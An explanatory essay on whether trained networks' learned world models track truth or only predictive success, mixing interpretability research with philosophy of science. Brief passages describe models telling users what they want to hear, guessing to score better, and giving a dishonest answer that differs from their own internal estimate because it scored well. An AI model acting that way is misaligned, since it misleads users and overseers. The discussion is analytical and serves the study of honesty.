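# Do Learned World Models Track Truth or Only Predictive Usefulness?

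## What it means for a trained model to track truth

In machine learning, a world model is structure inside a trained system that stands for the states of the system's environment and how those states change. The idea came from psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out actions on it before taking them, and AI researchers took up the suggestion early, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Many current AI systems get their world models, if they have any, as a by-product of learning to predict something such as the next word of a document or the weather six hours from now.

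Philosophers of science have long argued over whether a theory that predicts well is therefore likely to be true. The same question arises for trained models, though a model's "theory" consists of millions or billions of numerical weights that no person chose.

Suppose a weather station's thermometer reads two degrees high, so the log shows 20 °C when the air is at 18 °C, and nobody has noticed. An engineer trains a model on years of the log, and it learns to predict the next hourly entry very well. Does anything inside the model correspond to the air temperature?

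### What the training score measures

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* divides the training of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, a word or part of one, in a huge amount of text. Instruction tuning continues this training on instructions paired with correct responses. In preference alignment, people choose between two possible continuations, and training makes the kind they chose more likely.

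The score in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the loss at that position is

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The training procedure averages these losses over a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average. Then it repeats this with more text.

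The formula uses only one number from the model, the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Two models with identical outputs therefore get the same score, even if their internal activity differs. The formula's only information about the world is which token appeared at that position.

If the air at the weather station will be 18 °C at three o'clock, the log entry will be 20, so training penalizes a model that outputs 18. The best predictor of the log therefore reproduces the two-degree error. But the score doesn't determine how the model arrives at 20. The model might represent only the readings and extrapolate from recent ones, or it might estimate the air temperature and add two degrees.

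Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that it is a mistake to infer how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Some sceptics make this inference when they claim that a model cannot really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Tracking the air temperature could be a good way to predict the log, and finding out whether a trained model does this requires looking inside it.

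### Looking for a world model

The air temperature at the station is a hidden state, or latent variable, which is a feature of the world that influences the data but does not appear in them. People use the term "world model" so loosely that arguments about it are often unproductive. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a precise criterion for whether a network models a hidden state.

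Their set-up has a world, an observation function that turns the world into data (here, the thermometer and whoever keeps the log), and a network that turns the data into internal activity and then into an output. Write φ for some simple description of the world, such as "the air temperature now", and g for some simple function of the network's internal activity, such as a weighted sum over its artificial neurons. The network contains a world model when the two agree:

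φ(world) = g(internal activity produced by observing that world)

In practice the equality only has to hold approximately. It matters more that the functions are simple, because a sufficiently complex g could do the modelling itself, and we would then learn little about the network from its success.

Researchers usually look for g by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal activity. Probes succeed rather easily, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it from the raw data. It counts as "emergent" only if no simple function could extract it from the output, since otherwise the task more or less forces the network to contain it. It is "causal" if it affects the network's output.

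Their example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment, although the network had not been trained to detect it. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text.

The weather station example does badly on the first of these conditions. The air temperature is always the latest log entry minus two, so a probe that finds it inside the log model recovers only information that was already in the log. Because the error is constant, a successful probe cannot show whether the model distinguishes the air temperature from the instrument's reading.

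The definition covers the state of the world but not how states change. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) describes the prevailing conception as also including the rules of change, and "world model" here includes both. The definition also allows a world model to be "local", meaning valid only for some situations. Li and colleagues speculate that a local world model is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

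### How an internal state can be true or false

A pattern of activity in a network tracks truth if it stands for some variable, it varies with that variable, and the rest of the system uses it accordingly. This standard differs from the one for sentences, which are true if things are as they state, because a pattern of activity doesn't state anything.

In machine learning, people often call any internal activity a "representation". Philosophers ask for more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if four things hold. The state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up under small changes in conditions; and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. "Carries information" has its technical sense of mutual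 information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

Here R is the internal state, z the feature, and H measures uncertainty. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense.

Information alone cannot settle what a state stands for. In the faulty thermometer example, the log entry and the air temperature determine each other exactly, so any state that carries information about one carries just as much about the other. Some philosophers use a stricter notion of information. For Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing required carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. A thermometer that reads high would then fail to represent the temperature, but we want to say that it represents the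 temperature wrongly.

Error is possible because the system uses its representations. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, counts a representation as incorrect when it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. For example, an internal "20" is correct if the later layers use it as the next log entry, but wrong by two degrees if they use it as the air temperature.

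Suppose the log also records whether the pond beside the station has frozen. Ice forms when the air has been at about 0 °C for a while, which appears in the log as 2. A model that works only with readings can learn that ice goes with a reading of 2, a rule that holds throughout the log. Then the station replaces the thermometer, new readings are two degrees lower, and ice starts to appear at a reading of 0. The model's rule about ice is now false, and its rules about frost and fog may be too, whereas a model that represented air temperature separately from the instrument's error would have only one number to correct.

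The new thermometer is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. Such shifts are common. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compared AI weather and climate models trained on data from 1979 to 2014. Most of them produced temperatures that were too low for 2015 to 2024, a warmer decade.

The pond example also shows the difference between tracking truth and being predictively viable. A representation tracks truth if it varies with the fact it stands for, including in cases unlike the training data. It is predictively viable if it predicts the training data well enough to survive training, whether or not it is true. Before the repair, both versions of the log model are predictively viable.

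A model can be viable even if very little of it is true. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who keeps to the highways would do as well with it as with an accurate map. Quanta Magazine reports a similar case, in which a language model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers closed 1% of the streets at random, because it had learned a patchwork of local guesses instead of a coherent street map.

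### The world, the record and the grader

A model can be accurate about the world, about the record of the world in its training data, or about the judgments of whoever grades it. High accuracy about one does not guarantee high accuracy about the others.

For text, the gap between world and record is the difference between a claim being true and someone having made it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example "AI will never surpass humans". Finding that sentence in the training data shows only that someone wrote it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building this distinction into training. Their system would store most text as "source S asserted X" and treat "X is true" as a separate hidden variable whose probability it has to infer. They do not yet have a finished method for converting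 ordinary text into this form. They also assume that the facts behind the text will turn out to be its best explanation, which they say still needs testing. Ordinary pretraining does not separate truth from assertion. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, it fits the distribution of the text, including errors and half-truths.

Sensor records have the same gap, and the faulty thermometer has a real counterpart in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with short-range forecasts. Many AI weather models train on ERA5, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) compared ERA5 with GraphCast's six-hour forecasts. On about 7% of days, GraphCast's morning temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 K colder than ERA5's.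 ERA5 was wrong on those days because a cluster of Ethiopian stations often skips the nine o'clock report and sends one at noon, and the ERA5 procedure occasionally accepted the noon temperature as the morning one. GraphCast mostly did not reproduce these errors, even though its training data contained them. On error-free mornings, it had a small warm bias of 0.14 K in the region, which was warmer than its bias in almost 99% of comparable land areas.

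GraphCast would behave in much the same way if it had only learned to predict the record accurately, although Christensen and colleagues take the result as a hint that it learned about the weather itself. Its training penalises squared error, so when it cannot foresee a jump, its best prediction is the average over mornings with and without one. With jumps of around 3 K on 7% of mornings, its predictions would be warm by about 0.2 K, or less if one counts the earlier years, when jumps were rarer. This is close to the bias that Christensen and colleagues measured.

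In their other, more telling test, the starting data contained a spuriously warm morning, but the forecast for six hours later shifted by only about 0.1 K, so the model was giving the bad value little weight. But ERA5's entries for that later hour are almost free of the error, so training on the record rewards discounting it. When an error is occasional and the rest of the data contradict it, predicting the record is largely the same as tracking the world. The station thermometer is the harder case because its error is in every entry.

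Grading can give a model another target besides truth. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model with no information about someone's birthday scores better, on average, by guessing a date. Preference alignment has a related weakness because it trains the model on what people approve of. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the result as models that get better at telling users what they want to hear. At the weather station, where the air is at 18 degrees, a grader who checks answers against the log will reward 20, and one who goes by how warm the afternoon feels might reward 22.

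The difference between what is true and what the grader rewards is also why truthfulness and honesty need separate definitions. By the definitions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches the speaker's own beliefs. Suppose the log model is asked how warm it is outside and wrongly answers 20. If its only internal estimate is 20, the answer is honest. If it holds an estimate of 18 but gives the logged figure because that is what scored well, the answer is dishonest. Developers cannot reward honesty directly because they have no direct access to what the model believes. They can reward true answers where they know the truth, but a model trained this way may still behave dishonestly outside its training conditions.

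### Realist, instrumentalist and structural views

What we should expect to find inside the log model, or a far larger one, depends on training pressure, which is the combined effect of the loss, reward, data and architecture on what a model is likely to learn. There are three main views of what this pressure leads models to learn.

On the realist view, we should expect a model that predicts very well to have true representations of hidden states. A model that predicted the log, the pond and the readings of neighbouring stations very well would probably come to represent the air temperature.

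On the instrumentalist view, training selects only for predictive success, so we should not expect a model to track truth beyond that. Training pushes the log model towards 20, and if 18 appears anywhere inside the model, it is there by luck or because it is convenient.

On the structural view, models capture real relations that matter for their tasks, but not the nature of things or everything about them. The model trained on the temperature log will correctly represent the afternoon as six degrees warmer than the dawn, even if its zero point is wrong. That difference is true of the air as well as the log.

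The choice affects several practical problems. One is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents. If the log model never formed an estimate of the air temperature, no method of questioning will extract one. Another is interpreting honesty probes, which try to infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. They could instead be detecting what people usually write or what a grader would accept. A third is detecting useful falsehoods, false representations that a model relies on because they improve its training score. A log model that treated the logged temperature as the actual air temperature would contain one, and no test against the log would reveal it.

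## Why realists expect good predictors to recover the world

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". Physical theories describe electrons and fields that nobody can see, yet their predictions keep coming true. If nothing like electrons existed, this success would be an astonishing coincidence, so realists conclude that successful theories are at least roughly true. Realists about trained networks make a version of this argument, which philosophers call the no-miracles argument.

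### The argument from success

In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears scratching in the wall and keeps losing cheese infers that there is a mouse, and the realist likewise infers from a theory's successes that it is true. The best available explanation may still be wrong, so Musgrave concludes only that it is reasonable to believe the theory tentatively.

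A rival explanation is that the theory merely gets the observable facts right. Musgrave replies that this restates what needed explaining. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it had rained" does not.

But truth can explain only consistent success, because a theory that has failed somewhere is not true. Ptolemy's astronomy put a motionless earth at the centre of the universe, yet it predicted the apparent motions of the planets well. Musgrave explains its success by what it shared with Copernicus's theory. In Copernicus's system, some planets seem to drift backwards at regular intervals because the earth overtakes them, and Ptolemy reproduced this drift by adding extra circles to their paths. Predictive success may therefore show only that part of a theory resembles the truth.

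The argument applies fairly directly to networks. When a network predicts well in situations that were not in its training data, its success needs an explanation, and one possible explanation is that it contains structure corresponding to the hidden states. Success on the training data is much less surprising, since training fits the network to that data. Realists about networks also have a mathematical argument, which does not depend on intuitions about what would be a miracle.

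### What an optimal predictor must keep track of

Suppose a network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries forward only its internal state. If two histories imply different futures, there must be some continuation after which the probability of the next symbol differs between them. If the network were in the same state after both histories, it would make the same forecast after that continuation, and the forecast would be wrong in at least one case. Expected cross-entropy loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. So a network that predicts every future as well as possible must be in different states after the two histories.

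Often the cheapest way to do this is to track the hidden cause. Imagine a coin that is either of type A, which lands heads with probability 0.9, or of type B, which lands heads with probability 0.1. The two types start out equally likely, and after each toss the coin switches type with probability 0.1. An observer sees only heads and tails. After one head, the observer should reason as follows:

belief that the coin was type A = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

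belief in type A before the next toss = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

chance of heads on the next toss = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

The pair of probabilities (0.82, 0.18) is the observer's belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state given everything seen so far. It contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. A count of heads would predict less well because order matters. The chance of another head is about 0.40 after a head and then a tail, but about 0.60 after a tail and then a head.

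The same calculation works for any hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. On seeing a symbol, the observer updates by

new belief in state j ∝ sum over i of [old belief in state i × P(emit this symbol and move to j, starting from i)]

and then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one. Nobody writes this rule into a network. If the argument is right, training should produce something equivalent to it, and researchers can work out what the beliefs ought to be before they look.

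### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They needed an experiment because a transformer can draw on its activity at every earlier position, which makes it less obvious that it must carry a compact summary forward. They trained one network on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional final-layer activity to the triangle reproduced this fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle.

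Mess3 has the same weakness as the coin. The coin's chance of heads is always 0.1 + 0.8 × (belief in type A), so any model that outputs the right forecast trivially contains the belief. Shai and colleagues' second process avoids this. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where a triple starts gives even odds for the second bit whatever the first one was, but must remember the first to predict the third. On this process, distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The researchers found these beliefs only when they combined the activity of all layers. Someone else has built a transformer by hand that solves this task without representing beliefs linearly,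 so the task does not require the linear form that training finds.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) later found that transformers carry out a partial version of the belief update, in parallel, because of how their attention mechanism works. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five independent hidden processes whose outputs they had merged into a single symbol. Tracking all combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The networks ended up using about 11, although nothing in the data marked which part of a symbol came from which process.

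This result is encouraging for realists, because the networks recovered the real parts of a world from data in which those parts were merged. The follow-up is less encouraging. Shai and colleagues replaced some symbols with random ones, so that an ideal observer's beliefs about the five processes became correlated. The networks still began by representing the processes separately, which made their predictions less accurate. They later moved to a fuller representation when the noise was heavy, but stayed close to the separate one when a fifth of the symbols were randomised. A preference for simple parts can therefore lead to a false picture as well as a true one, and whether training corrects a false picture depends on how much accuracy is lost by keeping it.

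Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, which raises the question of which hidden process a belief state is about. The coin's statistics would be the same whether somebody were swapping two coins or switching a magnet under the table. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect networks to track the states of a minimal model, and Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) support this in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained networks on sequences that no finite hidden Markov model can generate, but that have a compact description in the mathematics of a single quantum bit. The networks' internal geometry matched that description. Such a match is evidence about the most economical way to predict the data, but it doesn't settle how the data were produced.

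In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of two interacting agents (simple automata) and found a separate belief about each agent, with R² of at least 0.992. When they overwrote the belief about one agent, the forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, though this didn't work for every process they tried. But they also proved that any joint process can be described as two agents responding to each other, so finding beliefs about "agents" inside a network doesn't show that agents produced its data.

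All of these networks were small and trained on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six off-the-shelf language models. They prompted each one with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, repeated this for 40 different hidden Markov models, and could decode the belief state from the language models' activity with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief shifted the predictions accordingly. This is impressive because the language models had probably never seen these processes, most of which were new designs. Still, Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that the models predicted nearly optimally. The main model they studied typically predicted only as well as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. And since a belief contains the next-letter forecast, part of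 the effect of inserting a belief may come from that forecast alone.

Recovery is weaker when the hidden variable is one influence among many. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while pushing its internal activity in one of eight directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens. A small transformer then learned from the text alone. A probe on this transformer identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model, and matched that observer's beliefs with R² = 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text with the same eight directions but a different switching rule, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. So the probe mostly found recognition of the styles the eight directions produce, and rather little knowledge of the switching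 rule.

### When the data can fix the hidden variables

Tracking a belief over some hidden process is weaker than recovering the world's own variables. Recovering them requires that they be identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them, except for harmless relabelling. Hidden variables generally aren't identifiable, because one can transform variables of any distribution into independent, normally distributed ones, rotate those, and undo the transformation. This produces a new set of hidden variables that has the same distribution and fits the observations equally well. Any proof that networks recover the true variables must add assumptions that rule out such alternatives.

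Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, add two conditions. The model has to solve many tasks, and it has to be the simplest of all the solutions that fit perfectly. In their set-up, the hidden state is a list of variables that each equal +1 or −1, and the observations determine it completely. They measure simplicity by degree. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product.

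Suppose a model stores z₁, which is +1 if it is raining and −1 if not, and z₂, which is +1 if the wind is from the west and −1 if not. A rival model could store z₁ and the product z₁z₂, which is +1 when rain and west wind are both present or both absent. The rival has the same information, since multiplying its two variables gives z₂. But the question "is the wind from the west?" has degree 1 for the first model and degree 2 for the rival. The degrees are reversed for the question "are rain and west wind both present or both absent?"

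Zhang and colleagues show that solving a single task directly is never more complex than solving it through a representation of the hidden variables, so a single task creates no pressure to form one. With many tasks, a shared representation can make the overall solution simpler. But if all conceivable tasks are equally likely, every lossless representation is equally good on average, a result they call "representational no free lunch". The true variables become the best representation once tasks that are simple in terms of them are somewhat more common. Under that condition, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest overall solution recovers all the hidden variables, up to order and sign.

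The proof needs some tasks of degree 1, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that this condition can often be dropped. It also needs an architecture for which "simple" means roughly what it means for the tasks. With a badly matched architecture, the simplest solution can be a scrambled version of the variables. The result also depends on the task distribution. In my rain example, if most tasks were simple in terms of z₁ and z₁z₂, the same theorem would favour the rival. The realist conclusion therefore assumes that the things we ask models to predict depend in simple ways on the world's real variables.

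Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, make their assumptions about the world itself. LeJEPA is a method for training a network, the encoder, that turns each image or video frame into a list of numbers. Training pulls the numbers for related frames together. It also keeps their overall distribution close to a standard bell curve, so the encoder can't succeed by giving every frame the same numbers. The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent and follow bell curves too, and that each changes between frames by

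z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value persists. Under these conditions the best possible encoder outputs the true hidden variables, up to a rotation or reflection.

The reason is that distortion makes a feature less predictable. Klindt and colleagues split any output of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of its variance. Its correlation between one frame and the next is

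w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, an undistorted variable has a correlation of 0.9 between frames, and one that is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. Training for this agreement therefore favours the undistorted variable. An encoder slightly short of the optimum is also only slightly wrong, and Klindt and colleagues bound the error.

They also proved the converse, that within a broader class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only bell-curve variables allow this linear guarantee. They illustrated the problem with a simulated two-joint robot arm. When they sampled joint angles from bell curves, the encoder recovered them from pixels with R² = 0.95. When the frames came from a trained controller moving the arm towards goals, the angles never accounted for more than half of the variation in the encoder's output. A linear probe could still recover each angle with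 R² of about 0.8 in the best case, so the encoder still represented the angles, but mixed with distortions of them.

Even in the ideal result, a rotation can blend two variables, such as position and brightness, into two mixtures. *DSReg* (2026) tries to recover each variable separately. The theorem also treats each variable as a deviation from its own average, which makes the weather station's logged temperature and the air temperature the same variable. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish which of the two a model has recovered.

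### How much success, and of what kind

Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument neglects base rates. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains the objection with a medical test. One person in a thousand has a disease, and the test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, because false alarms far outnumber real cases. Likewise, if true theories are rare enough, most successful theories will be false, even if each false theory is very unlikely to succeed. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, concludes that there is no realistic hope of reviving the argument.

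Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, reply that the argument works if it starts from the success rate of a whole field. Suppose 30 of every 100 theories in a field succeed, and a false theory succeeds at most 5% of the time. False theories can then account for at most 5 of the 30 successes, so at least 25 of the successful theories are true. Florian Boge doubts that past successes are much evidence about a new theory, just as a few decent weather forecasters in ancient Greece would be no reason to trust a newcomer. Nyström thinks this challenge fails. But the reply does require that the field have a good record and that false theories rarely succeed.

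For networks, the second condition depends on the test. Bayes' theorem gives

odds of truth after success = odds before × P(success if true) / P(success if false)

The weather station's two models, one of readings only and one of the air temperature, predict the log equally well (the likelihood ratio is 1), so no amount of success on the log is evidence for one over the other. Ice forecasts made with the new thermometer are better evidence because the two models disagree about them. Realists about science make a similar distinction when they give credit for predicting new phenomena but not for accommodating known ones.

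How well a model predicts also matters, because the coin example shows that a shortcut can do almost as well as tracking the belief. A model that ignores the past has an average loss of 0.693 per toss. Looking only at the last toss lowers this to 0.556, and tracking the belief over a long run lowers it to about 0.53. The shortcut gets more than four fifths of the possible improvement without maintaining a running belief. The mathematical argument for belief states applies to optimal predictors, so a model that is very good but not optimal can rely on a shortcut like this instead.

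Another objection to realism about science carries less weight against realism about networks. *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism (2022)* argues that scientists rarely accept an explanation that neither makes new predictions nor unifies what they already know, and that realism does neither. The realist account of networks does make new predictions, such as the fractal that Shai, Marzen and colleagues calculated before they found it. Researchers can also estimate base rates directly, by training many networks on worlds whose hidden states they know and counting how often the networks represent those states. So far they have mostly done this in small worlds they designed themselves, where the hidden states are few and matter a great deal for prediction. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the hidden causes behind ordinary text.

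## Why instrumentalists expect only predictive success

Realists ask how a theory could predict so well if it were false. Instrumentalists think predictive success has ordinary explanations that don't require the theory to be true. Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known one in 1980, as part of a view he called constructive empiricism.

### Aiming only at the observable

Van Fraassen holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are all true. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons has to believe only that it is empirically adequate, and may stay agnostic about whether electrons exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, empirical adequacy is a stronger condition than fitting the existing data, because the theory must be right about every observable event, past or future,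 whether or not anyone observes it. "Observable" means observable with unaided human senses. A distant moon counts because we could see it if we were near it, but a cell doesn't, because a microscope shows us only an image.

Unlike many earlier instrumentalists, van Fraassen takes statements about electrons literally, as true or false. The instrumentalist view of networks resembles his in that its holders can grant that an internal state of the weather station's log model is true or false of the air without expecting it to be true.

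For van Fraassen, what counts as observable depends on who is observing. This extends naturally to a network if we count as observable whatever its training data record. Anyone standing beside the station can feel the air, but the air temperature is as unobservable for the log model as an electron is for us. Paul Churchland objected that van Fraassen's line between the observable and the unobservable is arbitrary, since it is only an accident that humans can change their location but not their size. The line is even easier to move for a network, because an engineer could add the air temperature to the data by installing a second thermometer. The instrumentalist's expectation therefore depends on the dataset, but this doesn't refute it.

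Van Fraassen answers the no-miracles argument by saying that every theory is "born into a life of fierce competition" and only the successful ones survive. Today's theories predict well because scientists threw out the ones that didn't. Training a network is almost a literal case of this selection. Each update moves the weights away from settings that predicted badly, and developers discard whole models that score poorly.

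Realists usually reply that selection explains why all the surviving theories are successful, but not what makes any one of them succeed. If a club admits only people who can swim a mile, the rule explains why every member can, but to explain how a particular member does it, we have to look at her lungs and her stroke. Likewise, we can know why training kept a network without knowing what inside it produces the good predictions.

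The reply is correct, but it gives realists limited help, because the good predictions could come from a rule that holds only in the log. Selection alone, however, cannot explain success in conditions that played no part in the selection, such as correct ice forecasts after the station replaces its thermometer.

### Successful theories that were false

Van Fraassen allows that someone may rationally believe more than the evidence compels, and he does not rest his case on the history of science. Other critics of realism use that history to challenge the link between success and truth directly. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we can tell, refer to nothing. Examples include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off), caloric (a fluid of heat)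 and the aether (a medium for light waves). Laudan argues that a theory about things that don't exist can't be even approximately true. He guesses that for every highly successful past theory whose terms do refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms don't.

The resulting argument, which philosophers call the pessimistic induction, is that if most successful theories of the past were false, most of today's probably are too. Laudan also gives examples of theories that were roughly true but unsuccessful. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did badly for some thirty years, while geologists who thought the continents never moved sideways were successful.

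Some realists answer that their claim covers only mature sciences. Laudan points out that the aether theories belonged to nineteenth-century mathematical physics, which is as mature as any science the realists have in mind.

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos have a better answer. They credit only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts, Psillos argues that the successful predictions of caloric theory follow from weaker assumptions, without the claim that heat is a substance. Kyle Stanford objects that realists use current science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two will inevitably seem to coincide. Psillos replies that one can often identify the parts that produced the successes independently. Einstein, for instance,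 could tell that Newton's law of attraction accounted for 531 arc-seconds per century of the drift in Mercury's orbit without relying on his own theory of gravity.

Researchers can test which parts of a network affect its output by changing an internal state and seeing whether the output changes, as in the experiments that overwrote a network's representations. But a part that affects the output may encode a rule that holds only in the training conditions, as the log model's rule about ice does.

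Peter Lewis makes the same base-rate objection to Laudan that Howson made to the no-miracles argument. Suppose that only 20 of every 1,000 theories are true, that all 20 succeed, and that 5% of the 980 false ones also succeed. That gives 49 successful false theories and 20 successful true ones. Most successful theories are then false, but success still raises the probability that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. With the same error rate, even Laudan's six-to-one ratio would be unsurprising if about one theory in 120 were true. So Laudan's list doesn't show that success is poor evidence of truth. Lewis's argument doesn't settle whether any given successful theory is more likely true than false.

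Laudan's sample is also unrepresentative, since he chose theories for having been successful and all of them date from before the twentieth century. Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists currently accept 72% of them and have abandoned 15%. This supports realism only weakly, because some of the accepted theories may be too recent for anyone to have had time to overturn them. A more persuasive objection to Laudan is that theories such as the humoral theory of medicine never had evidence comparable to what a modern theory has. But that objection doesn't apply to the cases in a later list by Peter Vickers, such as Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionized helium, which he made with a model of the atom that physicists no longer believe.

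### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford thinks Laudan's critics and defenders have both neglected the most serious problem for realism. In a 2006 book, he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the ones they held. Choosing the best theory on a list reliably finds the truth only if the truth is on the list. Stanford attributes this failure to human minds, which are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities (quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*).

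An obvious reply is that science doesn't depend on any one mind, so thousands of chemists might together think of an alternative that each would probably have missed. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers two answers to this objection and finds both lacking. He also argues that Stanford gives no evidence that today's accepted theories are likely to have unconceived rivals. Realists who accept Psillos's answer to Laudan can use it again here. If the parts of a theory that produce its success tend to last, a successor that nobody has yet imagined will probably keep them.

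Kitcher is less patient with such worries and wants to see a rival theory before he doubts the present one. He seems to dismiss them too quickly. The scientists in Stanford's examples couldn't have produced a rival either, so not having one was poor evidence that their own theory was true.

A large network can represent an enormous range of models, including many that no person has thought of, which gives it one advantage over a scientist. But many of the models it can represent fit its data equally well. The researchers who study the network still have Stanford's problem. They can train a probe for air temperature because they have the concept of air temperature. If the network relies on another quantity that usually accompanies air temperature, the probe may still succeed, and the researchers may never think to look for the other quantity.

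### Two models with the same score

Philosophers call this situation underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of violent video games and playground aggression. If the two are correlated, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as neglect, may cause both.

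To put numbers on this, let X be 1 if a child often plays violent games and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the child is aggressive and 0 if not. Suppose that each is 1 for half of all children, and that X and Y agree with probability 0.8. A model in which X causes Y can generate this data by tossing a fair coin for X and then copying the result to Y with probability 0.8. A model in which Y causes X does the same in the other order. Both give

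P(X = 1, Y = 1) = P(X = 0, Y = 0) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

P(X = 1, Y = 0) = P(X = 0, Y = 1) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Both models therefore have an average cross-entropy loss of 1.19 per child. Data from a million more children would not distinguish them. Neither would a preference for simpler models, because both have the same number of adjustable parameters.

They come apart if someone intervenes. Suppose an experimenter sets X to 1 by making randomly chosen children play the games. Then

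if X causes Y, P(Y = 1) = 0.8

if Y causes X, P(Y = 1) = 0.5

In the second model, the experimenter has overridden any effect aggression had on the choice of games, and each child still has a 0.5 chance of being aggressive. If 16 of 20 children in the experiment were aggressive, the result would favour "X causes Y" over "Y causes X" by about 47 to 1. If only about half were, the experimenter would also have to set Y to find out whether Y causes X or a third factor causes both, because both models predict 0.5 when the experimenter sets X.

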